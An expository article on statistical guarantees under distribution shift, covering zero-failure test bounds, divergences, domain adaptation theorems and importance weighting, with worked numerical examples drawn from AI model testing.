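# Domain adaptation bounds and distributionally robust guarantees under bounded shift

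## What a test result says, and about which inputs

Guarantees under distribution shift are theorems that limit how often a model fails on one population of inputs when it has been tested only on another. Most of them come from two bodies of theory. Domain adaptation theory, a branch of machine learning, bounds a classifier's error in a new domain by its error in the old one plus a measure of the distance between them. Distributionally robust optimisation, a method from operations research and statistics, bounds the worst result over all populations within a chosen distance of the tested one.

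*A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) describes a spam filter that is trained on a person's work mailbox and then used unchanged on the same person's home computer. The work mailbox held few private messages, so the filter may well classify many of the private messages at home as spam. Similarly, AI developers test a chatbot on prompts that they wrote or collected, and then the public sends it different ones.

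### Loss, risk and the two distributions

A model f takes an input x and returns an answer f(x). The correct answer is y. A loss function ℓ gives each answer a loss between 0 and 1, with higher values for worse answers. In a pass/fail test, the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass.

A distribution gives every possible input, paired with its correct answer, a probability. P is the source distribution, from which the testers draw their inputs. Q is the target distribution, the inputs the model meets in use. The risk of f under P is its expected loss there:

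R_P(f) = E_P[ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

With a pass/fail loss, R_P(f) is the failure rate testers would find if they could keep drawing inputs from P forever. R_Q(f) is the average loss under Q. If the model's answers vary from run to run, as those of language models usually do, both risks also average over that randomness. Testers can't observe either risk directly. They see the empirical risk, the average loss on the n inputs they ran, which the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) treats as an approximation to the true risk.

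The quality of the approximation depends on how the inputs were chosen. The standard assumption is independent sampling, where each input comes from P and no draw affects any other. In practice this assumption can fail unnoticed, for instance when 3,000 test prompts are rewordings of thirty originals. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026), a study of what failure-free audits of AI agents can prove, constructs an extreme case. A hidden condition holds for a whole run with probability r, and every attempt in the run succeeds if it holds and fails if it doesn't. Testing two steps in separate runs then gives a success rate of r for each. Multiplying these rates gives r² as the probability that the agent completes both steps in one run, but the true probability is r. For r = 0.01, that is one run in 100 instead of one in 10,000.

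### 3,000 prompts without a failure

Suppose a developer draws 3,000 prompts independently from P, runs the model on each, and finds no failure. Let p be the unknown failure rate under P. The model passes any one prompt with probability 1 − p, and independence allows multiplication, so it passes all of them with probability (1 − p)^3000. The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The limit on p is the value at which that probability has dropped to 5%:

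(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05

3000 · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996

p = 1 − e^(−2.996/3000) ≈ 0.000998

A model that fails on at least one in 1,000 prompts would therefore produce a clean record less than 5% of the time, so the usual statement is that, with 95% confidence, the failure rate under P is below about 0.001. The 95% describes the procedure, which would set the limit too low for at most 5% of models if a developer applied it to many. It is not the probability that this particular model's failure rate is below the limit.

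For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is roughly 3/n, which doctors call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it for n above 30 to surgeons reporting series of operations without deaths or complications. The same caution applies here, because zero failures in 3,000 is consistent with a failure rate of zero but also with a rate of one in 1,100. At the higher rate, a service that answers a million prompts a day would fail on about 900 of them.

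Lowering the limit tenfold takes ten times as many prompts with no failures, and a single failure among the 3,000 would raise it to about 0.0016. In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a simulation of 1 million. By the formula above, ruling out a failure rate that high would take about 30 million conversations with no failures.

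The calculation also assumes that the developer fixed the number 3,000 beforehand. Someone who recomputes the limit after every batch, and stops when it looks good enough, has more than one chance to be wrong. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure whose limit holds whenever the tester stops. That limit applies to a slightly different quantity, the probability that the next run shows a kind of failure that no earlier run has shown. In the basic set-up, the test inputs come from the deployment distribution, so P and Q coincide. An extension covers test inputs from a different distribution when the tester knows the shift.

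That caution is easy to lose because the number 0.001 can be quoted without its distribution. The derivation does not involve Q. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports such a result well. Its system uses language models to translate English descriptions into SysML v2, a modelling language for engineers, and revises each draft until a checker finds no errors. All 604 test cases ended free of errors, which puts the failure rate below about 0.5% with 95% confidence. The paper applies this limit only to cases "drawn from this evaluated four-backend mixture" and disclaims any conclusion about arbitrary English input.

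A limit on the failure rate certified under P may not hold under another distribution Q. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 under P is in Welsh, and the model fails on every Welsh prompt and on nothing else. Its failure rate under P is 0.0001, below the certified limit of 0.001. A test of 3,000 prompts from P has a probability of 0.9999^3000, or about 74%, of containing no Welsh and therefore recording no failures. The developer then launches the product in Wales, where one prompt in 20 is in Welsh. Under this new distribution Q, the failure rate is 0.05, fifty times the certified limit. The developer made no statistical error, because the limit was certified only for P and still holds there.

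Tests of AI systems often start further from Q than this. Williams and colleagues observe that developers pick many evaluation prompts because they are difficult, severe or adversarial, so P is deliberately unrepresentative of real use. They instead take conversations from an earlier model's real traffic and have the new model write the next reply. Their forecasts of how often a model would misbehave were off by an average factor of 1.75 when the conversations came from recent OpenAI traffic, and 2.44 when they came from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Even with recent traffic, they present the forecasts as conditional on the conversations sampled, because new tools, world events and seasons change what people ask.

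### Ways in which inputs change

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, writes the problem as an identity:

R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + Δ(f)

Here Δ(f) is the change in error caused by the change in distribution. The test bounds the first term. What we can conclude about Δ(f) depends on which part of the distribution has changed. The literature distinguishes the main cases by splitting the probability of a pair (x, y) into the probability of the input, P(x), and the probability of each answer given that input, P(y | x).

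Under **covariate shift**, the frequency of inputs changes but the correct answer for each stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Dark images become common, but the correct label for a pedestrian is still "pedestrian". The Welsh launch is also a covariate shift.

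**Label shift** changes how often each label occurs, but not the distribution of inputs for a given label. *Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift* (2023) gives the example of flu season, when pneumonia cases surge but pneumonia produces the same symptoms as before. A patient with a given set of symptoms is now more likely to have pneumonia, so P(y | x) changes too. Label shift therefore generally breaks the covariate shift assumption that P(y | x) stays fixed, and a method designed for one kind of shift can give wrong results under the other.

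**Concept shift** is a change in the correct answer for the same input. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of patchy opacity on a chest X-ray, which a radiologist might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. The images need not differ, so no method that looks only at inputs can detect this kind of change.

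The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) applies the same three categories to large general-purpose models. Zhao warns against naming a shift without asking whether the part that is supposed to stay stable really does. That question is hard to answer for a chatbot, because its traffic mixes questions whose answers can change, such as "Who is the prime minister?" after an election, with questions whose answers never do, such as "What is 17 × 23?"

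Covariate shift in real prompts is large enough to measure. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, grouped WildChat prompts by date, user group and place. They compared the groups with MAUVE, a score of the similarity between two bodies of text on which values near 0 mean a large difference. Prompts from different periods scored 0.54 on average, and prompts from different places scored 0.05. They then fine-tuned three open models, of 7 to 14 billion parameters, on one group's prompts and compared each with a copy trained on the target group's prompts. A judge model preferred the copy's answer in 73% of comparisons on average, and in 88% when the shift was between user groups. This is evidence that the shift matters, but the 73% is not a failure rate, because an answer can lose a comparison and still be acceptable.

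The change can be milder between successive versions of one product. Williams and colleagues separated the error caused by using old conversations from the error caused by an imperfect copy of the production environment. Their worst forecast for GPT-5.4, about the model using a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched, was too low by a factor of 21. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. When a system uses tools, their output is part of the input, so P has to describe that output too.

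### Density ratio, support and three divergences

To limit the shift term, a theorem needs a number for how different P and Q are. Most of the candidates start from the density ratio

w(x) = Q(x) / P(x),

which is how many times more likely an input is under Q than under P. For a Welsh prompt in the invented case it is 0.05/0.0001 = 500. For any other prompt it is 0.95/0.9999, slightly below 1.

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives positive probability. If Q gives positive probability to an input outside the support of P, such as a prompt that calls a tool released after the test, the density ratio there is infinite. A larger test would eventually have found the inputs whose ratio is 500, but no number of draws from P will produce an input outside its support.

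*On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) reviews ten ways to turn such differences into a single number. Three recur throughout the theory of shift and are written here for distributions over a countable set of inputs, with Q first where order matters.

Total variation distance is half the summed difference in probability:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |Q(x) − P(x)|

It equals the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event, and it lies between 0 and 1.

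KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence or relative entropy, is the average logarithm of the density ratio under Q:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) ln( Q(x) / P(x) )

It measures how quickly a stream of inputs from Q gives itself away as not coming from P.

Chi-squared divergence squares the differences and divides by P:

χ²(Q‖P) = Σ (Q(x) − P(x))² / P(x)

This is the variance of the density ratio under P, so a few very large ratios can dominate it.

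All three are averages under P of a function of w: |w − 1|/2 for total variation, w ln w for KL and (w − 1)² for chi-squared. Gibbs and Su call this family f-divergences. KL and chi-squared are infinite if Q puts any probability outside the support of P, whereas total variation never exceeds 1. Wasserstein distance, also among their ten, is not in the family because it depends on how far apart the inputs are.

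Take a fair coin as P and a coin that lands heads 80% of the time as Q. The density ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for heads and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for tails. Then

TV = ½ (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3

KL(Q‖P) = 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193

χ²(Q‖P) = 0.3²/0.5 + 0.3²/0.5 = 0.36

The KL divergence of 0.193 is the average amount that each toss of the biased coin adds to the logarithm of the odds against fairness, so about 16 tosses bring the odds to 20 to 1. Exchanging the coins changes KL to 0.223 and chi-squared to 0.5625, while total variation stays at 0.3. Gibbs and Su caution that authors differ on the order of the arguments for chi-squared, and that some define total variation as twice the value used here. A reader who takes a radius from one paper and a formula from another should check both conventions.

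The choice of divergence matters far more for the Welsh prompts than for the coins, as the same calculations show.

| | Fair coin, then 80% heads | Welsh prompts, 0.01% then 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio | 1.6 | 500 |
| Total variation | 0.30 | 0.0499 |
| KL(Q‖P) | 0.193 | 0.262 |
| χ²(Q‖P) | 0.36 | 24.9 |

The launch in Wales is a small shift in total variation, a sixth of the distance between the coins, but its chi-squared divergence is nearly seventy times larger than theirs. Both figures are correct because total variation measures how much probability has moved, while chi-squared is sensitive to whether it moved onto inputs that almost never occur under P. A test drawn from P gives the least information about those inputs.

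### What bounded shift asserts

Bounded shift is the assumption that D(Q‖P) ≤ ρ for a chosen divergence D and radius ρ. Because this doesn't specify Q exactly, a guarantee based on it must hold for every distribution within the radius.

Total variation gives the shortest example of a guarantee built on it. Under covariate shift, and for a model that treats the same prompt the same way each time, the prompts on which it fails form a fixed set. P and Q cannot differ by more than TV(P, Q) in the probability they give to any set, so

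R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + TV(P, Q).

In the Welsh case the bound is 0.05 ≤ 0.0001 + 0.0499, with equality. The developer, however, knows only from the clean test that R_P(f) < 0.001, with 95% confidence. If the developer assumes a total variation of at most 0.05, the failure rate in use is below 0.051. Assuming at most 0.01 would lower that limit to 0.011, which is false in Wales, where the failure rate is 0.05.

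The result is a certificate, a proved upper limit on a failure rate that holds with a stated confidence under stated assumptions. All guarantees in this field need a risk measured under P, a distance from P to Q, and at least one assumption that the test alone cannot check. Some multiply the measured risk by a factor, whereas this one adds to it. Here the test cannot check two assumptions, that Q lies within a radius of 0.05 of P and that correct answers have not changed, because the 3,000 prompts came from P and provide no evidence about Q.

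Information about the radius must therefore come from a sample of real traffic, a restriction on who may use the model and for what, or somebody's judgement. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* that a radius that is too small may leave the true target outside the set, while one that is too large leads to excessive caution. They also note that reliable learning is generally impossible without any information about the shift. A shift is open-ended when nobody can state its distance in advance, and then there is no ρ to put into the formula.

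The untestable assumption can be about success rates rather than a distance. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider an agent that must pass four milestones to complete a dangerous task, and an audit that recorded ten failed attempts at each. This record shows, at 97.5% confidence, that the agent completes the task with probability at most 1 in 100 if it gets no more than 169 attempts and every failure sends it back to the beginning. If it keeps its progress after a failure, the limit is only 10 attempts. Both limits also require that the agent's success rates are never higher in real use than in the audit's prepared situations. They call this the transport assumption and state that the audit does not test it.

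Most results in domain adaptation theory have the same gap. In Redko and colleagues' summary table, 16 of the 24 entries for learning bounds are marked as containing a term that nobody can estimate from the available data. One of the 16 is the best-known bound in the field, which uses HΔH-divergence to measure the distance between P and Q by comparing how often pairs of classifiers disagree under each.

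## Bounding error in a new domain with a classifier-based divergence

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, arrive at that bound by way of a simpler one, which they prove and then give up. They study classifiers that sort inputs into two classes, and they let the correct answer to an input differ between the domains. Write y_P(x) for the correct answer under P and y_Q(x) for the correct answer under Q. The simpler bound is

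R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + d₁(P, Q) + min{ E_P|y_P(x) − y_Q(x)|, E_Q|y_P(x) − y_Q(x)| }

The last term measures how often the correct answers differ between the two domains, under whichever distribution makes this smaller. Under covariate shift it is zero, and the result is a looser form of the total variation bound above, because the middle term is the L1 distance, which is twice the total variation distance.

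Ben-David and colleagues have two objections to d₁. The first is that nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. Suppose a developer collects 10,000 test prompts and 10,000 prompts from real traffic. Most prompts longer than a few words occur only once, so the two samples share almost no prompts, and comparing their frequencies directly gives a distance close to the maximum of 2. Two samples of the same traffic would also give a distance close to 2.

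The other objection is that d₁ takes the largest difference over all sets of inputs, including sets that could never be exactly the inputs a classifier of the relevant kind gets wrong. For example, let the input be a number between 0 and 1, and divide that interval into 1,000 equal strips. P is uniform over the whole interval and Q is uniform over every second strip. The total variation distance is 0.5, so d₁ is 1 and the bound is useless. Now suppose the classifier labels an input as spam if it lies above some threshold, and the correct rule is also a threshold, at a slightly different place. The classifier then errs only between the two thresholds. The probability of any interval differs between P and Q by at most 0.001, so the error can rise by at most 0.001.

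### Two divergences and a four-step proof

The remedy is to take the maximum only over sets that the classifiers themselves can produce. Let H be a class of classifiers, for instance all linear classifiers on a given list of features. The H-divergence is

d_H(P, Q) = 2 max | P[h(x) = 1] − Q[h(x) = 1] |, over all h in H.

The HΔH-divergence does the same for disagreements between two members of the class:

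d_HΔH(P, Q) = 2 max | P[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] − Q[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] |, over all h and h′ in H.

Both lie between 0 and 2, and neither exceeds d₁. In the strips example, two thresholds disagree on an interval, so the HΔH-divergence is 0.002.

Disagreements matter because an error is a disagreement with the correct answer. If the correct rule belonged to H, the inputs on which f fails would be one of the sets in the definition, and the proof would be a single line. Usually it doesn't belong to H, so the proof goes through a stand-in. Let h* be the member of H with the smallest sum of source error and target error, and let λ be that sum:

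λ = R_P(h*) + R_Q(h*)

Write R_P(f, h*) for how often f and h* disagree under P, and R_Q(f, h*) for the same under Q. The classifier f must also belong to H. The first step is

R_Q(f) ≤ R_Q(h*) + R_Q(f, h*).

If f is wrong on an input, then either h* is wrong there too or the two disagree. The second step moves the disagreement from Q to P and pays for the difference:

R_Q(f, h*) ≤ R_P(f, h*) + | R_Q(f, h*) − R_P(f, h*) |

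The third step bounds that difference. Since f and h* are two members of H, it cannot exceed the largest difference over all pairs:

| R_Q(f, h*) − R_P(f, h*) | ≤ ½ d_HΔH(P, Q)

The fourth step repeats the reasoning of the first, this time under P. If f and h* disagree on an input, at least one of them is wrong there:

R_P(f, h*) ≤ R_P(f) + R_P(h*)

Adding these up gives

R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + ½ d_HΔH(P, Q) + λ.

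Only the third step measures the distance between the domains, and it doesn't use labels. A tester can therefore estimate the divergence from unlabelled inputs, which are usually easy to collect. The bound also holds for every classifier in H at once, which makes it looser than a bound for a single classifier could be.

### Estimating the divergence with a domain classifier

The divergence can be estimated with a domain classifier, which is trained on equally many unlabelled inputs from P and Q to predict whether an input came from P (marked 0) or Q (marked 1). Its balanced error is the average of its error rates on inputs from P and on inputs from Q, so guessing gives 0.5. Ben-David and colleagues prove that the divergence between the two samples is 2(1 − 2e), where e is the lowest balanced error that any classifier in the class achieves. For the HΔH-divergence, the class is HΔH, whose members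 output 1 exactly where two members of H disagree.

Suppose f has a source error of 0.02 and the best domain classifier has a balanced error of 30%. Half the divergence is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4, so

R_Q(f) ≤ 0.02 + 0.4 + λ = 0.42 + λ.

The true target error may still be 0.02. The bound excludes only values above 0.42 + λ, which is at least 21 times the measured error.

A domain classifier that does little better than guessing doesn't guarantee a small rise in the failure rate either. In the Welsh launch, the best classifier assigns Welsh prompts to Q and all others to P. It is wrong on 0.01% of the inputs from P and 95% of those from Q, a balanced error of 47.5%. Half the divergence is then 0.0499, which is exactly the rise in the failure rate. To keep the divergence term below 0.001, the best domain classifier would need a balanced error of at least 49.95%.

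The formula also requires the best domain classifier in the class, and training rarely finds it. If a developer's domain classifier has an error of 30% but the best one in HΔH has an error of 5%, the correct bound is 0.92 + λ, not 0.42 + λ. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own experiment, in which they trained linear classifiers to tell positive product reviews from negative ones. Their domain classifier gives only a lower limit on the H-divergence, which is itself a lower limit on the HΔH-divergence, and computing the upper limit that the theorem needs is intractable for linear classifiers. With clothing reviews as the target, the estimated distance alone was well above 1/2 for two source domains, books and DVDs. They present the resulting curves as similar in shape to the true error, with more errors for more distant domains, and not as numerical predictions.

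Then there is the cost of working with samples. The HΔH-divergence between two samples can be smaller than the one between the distributions, so the theorem adds a correction, which for m unlabelled inputs from each domain is

4 √( (2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m ).

Here 1 − δ is the confidence and v is the VC dimension of H, the size of the largest set of inputs that members of H can label in every possible way. A linear classifier on 999 features has a VC dimension of 1,000. With a million unlabelled inputs from each domain and 95% confidence:

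2 × 1,000 × ln(2,000,000) + ln 40 ≈ 29,021

4 √(29,021 / 1,000,000) ≈ 0.68

Even if the two samples were identical, f made no errors under P and λ were zero, the theorem would guarantee only a failure rate below 0.68. A service that must fail on fewer than one prompt in 1,000 needs a correction below 0.001, which takes about 900 billion unlabelled inputs from each domain. The lemma behind the theorem supports a factor of 2 in place of 4, which would halve the 0.68 but make no substantive difference. In the review experiment, Ben-David and colleagues left the correction out because they considered the unlabelled samples large. With a VC dimension of 1,601 and 5,000 to 6,000 reviews per domain, their formula gives a correction of about 9.

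The problem is much worse for neural networks. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) note in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* that the VC dimension of common networks grows at least as fast as the number of parameters times the number of layers. For a network with a million parameters, v is therefore in the millions.

### The term that needs target labels

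More unlabelled data would shrink the correction but could not determine λ, because the second term of λ is the error of h* under Q, and measuring that requires labelled inputs from Q. A tester with enough of those could measure R_Q(f) directly and would not need the bound. Ben-David and colleagues make the same point about training. In their experiment, they treat λ as negligible because one classifier probably works well for all products by giving positive weight to positive words. An upper limit on λ would also suffice, but Breitholtz and Johansson argue that finding one is equivalent to the original problem.

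λ is also where concept shift enters. Imagine a content filter whose operator changes its policy, so that the correct label is reversed for 10% of posts while the posts themselves stay the same. No domain classifier can do better than guessing, and the divergence is zero. But every classifier is wrong about each of those posts either before the change or after it, so λ is at least 0.10. Zhao's monograph reads a high λ in this way, as the absence of any rule in the class that works in both domains.

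The choice of H determines which term makes the bound loose. If H contains only the two constant classifiers, "always yes" and "always no", the divergence between any two distributions is zero, but λ is usually large. If H contains all possible classifiers, λ is zero under covariate shift, but the HΔH-divergence is the L1 distance, which Ben-David and colleagues set out to avoid.

One way to remove λ is to assume more. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) replaces it with the term from the simpler bound, the frequency with which correct answers differ between the domains. Under covariate shift that term is zero, which leaves only the source error and a divergence. The step that compares f with the correct rule then requires the correct rule to belong to H. Without this requirement, applying the bound to the class of constant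 classifiers would prove that covariate shift never does harm. Unlabelled data cannot confirm that the requirement holds either.

### Other losses and other divergences

Counting disagreements suits a classifier with two answers. It suits graded scores or numerical predictions less well. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, generalise the HΔH-divergence to other losses with the discrepancy distance:

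disc(P, Q) = max | E_P[ ℓ(h(x), h′(x)) ] − E_Q[ ℓ(h(x), h′(x)) ] |, over all h and h′ in H.

If the loss is 1 for a disagreement and 0 otherwise, this is half the HΔH-divergence. They also bound the error of estimating it from samples, using Rademacher complexity in place of the VC dimension. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can fit random labels on the inputs actually collected, so it can be small when the data are simple, whereas the VC dimension depends on the worst possible inputs.

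Later work brought in the f-divergences, the family that includes total variation, KL and chi-squared. Acuna, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *f-Domain-Adversarial Learning*, give a bound of the same three-part form for any member of the family. They hold f fixed and search over only one other classifier, which makes the maximum easier to compute. Wang and Mao (2024), in *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation*, found a mistake in the lemma which states that this restricted discrepancy never exceeds the full f-divergence. It fails because the definition takes an absolute value. Their corrected version drops the absolute value, and for KL it gives

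R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + √( 2 KL_{f,H}(Q‖P) ) + λ,

where KL_{f,H} is a restricted form of KL divergence that never exceeds the full one.

This does not help certification in a case like the Welsh launch. If H contains a classifier that disagrees with f only on Welsh prompts, the restricted KL equals the full value of 0.262 and the shift term is 0.72, compared with 0.0499 for total variation. The f-divergence versions have proved more useful as training objectives, and both papers report higher accuracy than earlier methods on standard adaptation benchmarks. The bounds still include λ, which Wang and Mao suggest may be unavoidable. Their replacement for it, the error of one domain's correct rule in the other domain, also needs target labels.

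### Aligned representations and a higher target error

The bound suggested a method called domain-adversarial training. A neural network first turns an input into a representation, a list of internal features, and then classifies the representation. If the representations of inputs from P and Q look alike, no domain classifier can separate them and the divergence between them is close to zero. The method trains the network to predict the source labels correctly and, at the same time, to produce representations that a domain classifier cannot separate. If training succeeds at both, the first two terms of the bound are small.

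Zhao and colleagues (2019) constructed an example in which aligning the domains makes the target error as large as possible. Under P, inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, and the correct label is 1 above −½. Under Q, inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, and the correct label is 1 below 1½. A classifier that outputs 1 between −½ and 1½ is right on every input in both domains, so λ is 0. A representation that adds 1 to inputs from P and subtracts 1 from inputs from Q makes both domains uniform between 0 and 1, but the label 1 now belongs to the upper half under P and the lower half under Q. At every point, a classifier's output is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so its two errors add up to 1, and a classifier with no source errors is wrong on every target input.

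The bound holds both before and after alignment. Let H be the classifiers that output 1 on a single interval. Before alignment, half the divergence is 1 because the domains don't overlap, and λ is 0. After alignment, half the divergence is 0 and λ is 1. The two terms still sum to 1, but the sum now comes entirely from λ, which a developer cannot estimate, instead of from the divergence, which a developer can estimate.

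Perfectly aligned representations also force some error whenever the labels differ in frequency between domains. Suppose 50% of the scans in a hospital's test set show a disease, against 10% of the scans in use. With perfect alignment, a classifier reports disease at the same rate in both domains, so its source and target errors must add up to at least 0.4, the difference between the two frequencies. Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound of this kind, using a distance between the two label distributions. Their bound gives only 0.07 here, and they point out that it isn't always the tightest possible.

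They also tested for the effect with networks that classify handwritten or photographed digits, using three datasets in which the ten digits occur with different frequencies. In all four adaptation tasks, target accuracy rose quickly, within ten iterations, and then declined slowly while source accuracy kept improving. Without target labels, a developer could measure only source accuracy and would miss the decline.

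### Bounds with numbers for deep networks

Breitholtz and Johansson list 25 published adaptation bounds and report that none of the original papers computed the value of its whole bound. They evaluated four bounds, two existing ones and two that they adapted, on digit images and chest X-rays. They deliberately chose favourable conditions, with covariate shift by construction and a largest density ratio of about 11. All four bounds came out above 1, so they gave no information about the error. Using part of the training data to choose a starting point for the analysis brought some of them below 1. The tightest of the four contains a term that they could compute only because they had the target labels. Another bound was nearly as tight and needs no target labels, but it reweights the source examples by the density ratio and so requires P to cover every input that Q can produce.

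Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, get usable numbers by asking for less. They bound the error of one trained network and not of a whole class. For any other classifier h, let

Δ(f, h) = R_Q(f, h) − R_P(f, h),

the rise in disagreement between f and h from source to target. If h is the correct rule y, this is the rise in f's error, so R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + Δ(f, y) exactly. Since y is unknown on the target, they train a critic, a classifier that agrees with f on source inputs and disagrees with it as often as possible on target inputs. They then assume that Δ(f, y) is no larger than Δ(f, critic), on the grounds that nature does not choose the correct answers to make f fail.

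With n_P labelled source inputs and n_Q unlabelled target inputs, the bound is the measured source error, plus the measured discrepancy of the critic, plus

√( (n_P + 4n_Q) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_P n_Q) ).

For a million inputs of each kind and 95% confidence, this correction is about 0.003, compared with 0.68 in the older theorem for a VC dimension of 1,000. It is much smaller because it covers only one network and one critic.

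Rosenfeld and Garg state that the assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from the sampling terms, so the proof cannot make the bound more credible than the assumption already was. The support for the assumption comes from how often the bound held in experiments. They tested it on 11 image datasets, covering object recognition, satellite pictures and medical images, with several training methods and δ set to 0.01. The critic was a linear classifier on either the network's deep features or its logits, the final scores for each class.

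On logits, the bound held for 98.9% of shifts when training was not domain-adversarial, and its average distance from the true error was 0.15. On deep features it always held, with an average distance of 0.28. Earlier methods, which estimate the error without bounding it, came closer on average but underestimated it in at least 70% of cases. With domain-adversarial training, the bound on logits held for 75% of shifts. Rosenfeld and Garg had predicted a drop because such training suppresses the differences that a critic needs in order to disagree.

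Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, tightened the bound. Where source and target inputs overlap, training pushes the critic both to agree and to disagree with f, which makes the critic more pessimistic than necessary. They use a domain classifier to discount disagreement in the overlap, and they assume that, within the overlap, f does no worse on target inputs than on source inputs. They tested the method on ten image datasets and one dataset of online comments.

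| Bound and training method, critic on logits | Held | Average distance from true error |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement discrepancy, ordinary training | 98.9% | 0.150 |
| Disagreement discrepancy, domain-adversarial training | 75.0% | 0.094 |
| Overlap-aware version, ordinary training | 93.4% | 0.119 |
| Overlap-aware version, domain-adversarial training | 73.3% | 0.074 |

The overlap-aware bound gives a better estimate of the error but a less reliable guarantee. With δ at 0.01, it should fail on at most 1% of shifts, but it failed on 6.6% under ordinary training. Most of these failures were small, and where only this bound failed, it was too low by 0.025 on average.

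Both versions depend on finding a critic that disagrees with f as much as possible. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that with more than two classes, minimizing the usual training loss, from Rosenfeld and Garg, can fail to maximize the discrepancy even with unlimited data. With ten classes, this happens on inputs whose density ratio lies between 1 and 1.8, where the critic must disagree with f to maximize the discrepancy but minimizes the loss by agreeing. A critic that falls short of the maximum makes the bound too low, so the earlier bounds may have been tight partly because of this error.

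Their corrected loss found the largest discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model, and in every case when they altered half of the target images to defeat the bound. Bounds based on it stayed within the allowed failure rate δ more reliably than bounds based on the original loss. But for small δ, which a safety certificate would use, both kinds of bound still failed more often than δ allows. Rosenfeld and Garg had found no such excess, but they checked only models trained without domain-adversarial methods, and the later test included some trained with them.

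*Bound to Disagree* (2026) uses disagreement for an easier problem, bounding a deep network's error on P. It combines a computable error bound for a second model with the measured disagreement between the two models on unlabelled inputs. Those inputs come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, so the guarantee does not cover Q.

In a shifted domain, the tightest of these bounds that held about as often as guaranteed was still 0.15 from the true error on average, 150 times a required failure rate of one in 1,000. All of these bounds are also for classifiers with a fixed list of answers. Two good replies to the same prompt may share few words, so counting disagreements between chatbots requires a definition of when two replies differ. Mishra and Liu leave that definition for language models to future work.

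## Importance weighting under covariate shift

A divergence summarizes the whole shift in one number. A tester who knows more, namely the density ratio w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) of every tested input, can estimate the target risk directly from tests on P. This method, importance weighting, multiplies the loss on each tested input by that input's density ratio, called its importance weight, and averages the products.

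### The identity and its two conditions

The method works because P(x) cancels:

E_P[ w(x) ℓ(f(x), y) ] = Σ P(x) · (Q(x)/P(x)) · ℓ(f(x), y) = Σ Q(x) · ℓ(f(x), y) = R_Q(f)

For any fixed model f, the weighted average over P equals the risk under Q, with no divergence term or λ.

The cancellation works only if the correct answer to each input is the same under P and Q, because the same loss ℓ(f(x), y) appears on both sides. The support of Q must also lie inside the support of P, because the sum over P contains only inputs that P can produce.

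If either condition fails, the weighted average still looks like an ordinary number. Suppose 2% of real prompts call a tool that did not exist during the test. The average then covers only the other 98%, and the true failure rate may be up to 0.02 higher. For the content filter whose operator changed its policy, every weight is 1, so the average is still the old failure rate.

Statisticians used the importance-weighting identity long before machine learning researchers did. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trace importance sampling to papers from 1952 and 1953. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, used it to fit models under covariate shift. With enough data, the density ratio is the best weight if the model family cannot represent the true relationship,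 and equal weights are best if it can. Using the identity to test a finished model is simpler, because it holds however good or bad the model is.

### What a weighted test is worth

The identity holds for the average over infinitely many tests, and a single test can be far from that average. In the Welsh launch, with weights of 500 for a Welsh prompt and 0.95 for any other, each Welsh prompt in a test of 3,000 adds 500/3,000, or about 0.167, to the weighted failure rate. Such tests contain no Welsh prompt 74% of the time and give 0. Another 22% contain one and give 0.167, and about 4% contain more. The results average 0.05, the true failure rate in Wales, but no single test of this size gives a figure close to it.

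The second moment of the weights, E_P[w²], measures this instability. The weights have a mean of 1 under P, and their variance is the chi-squared divergence, so

E_P[w²] = 1 + χ²(Q‖P).

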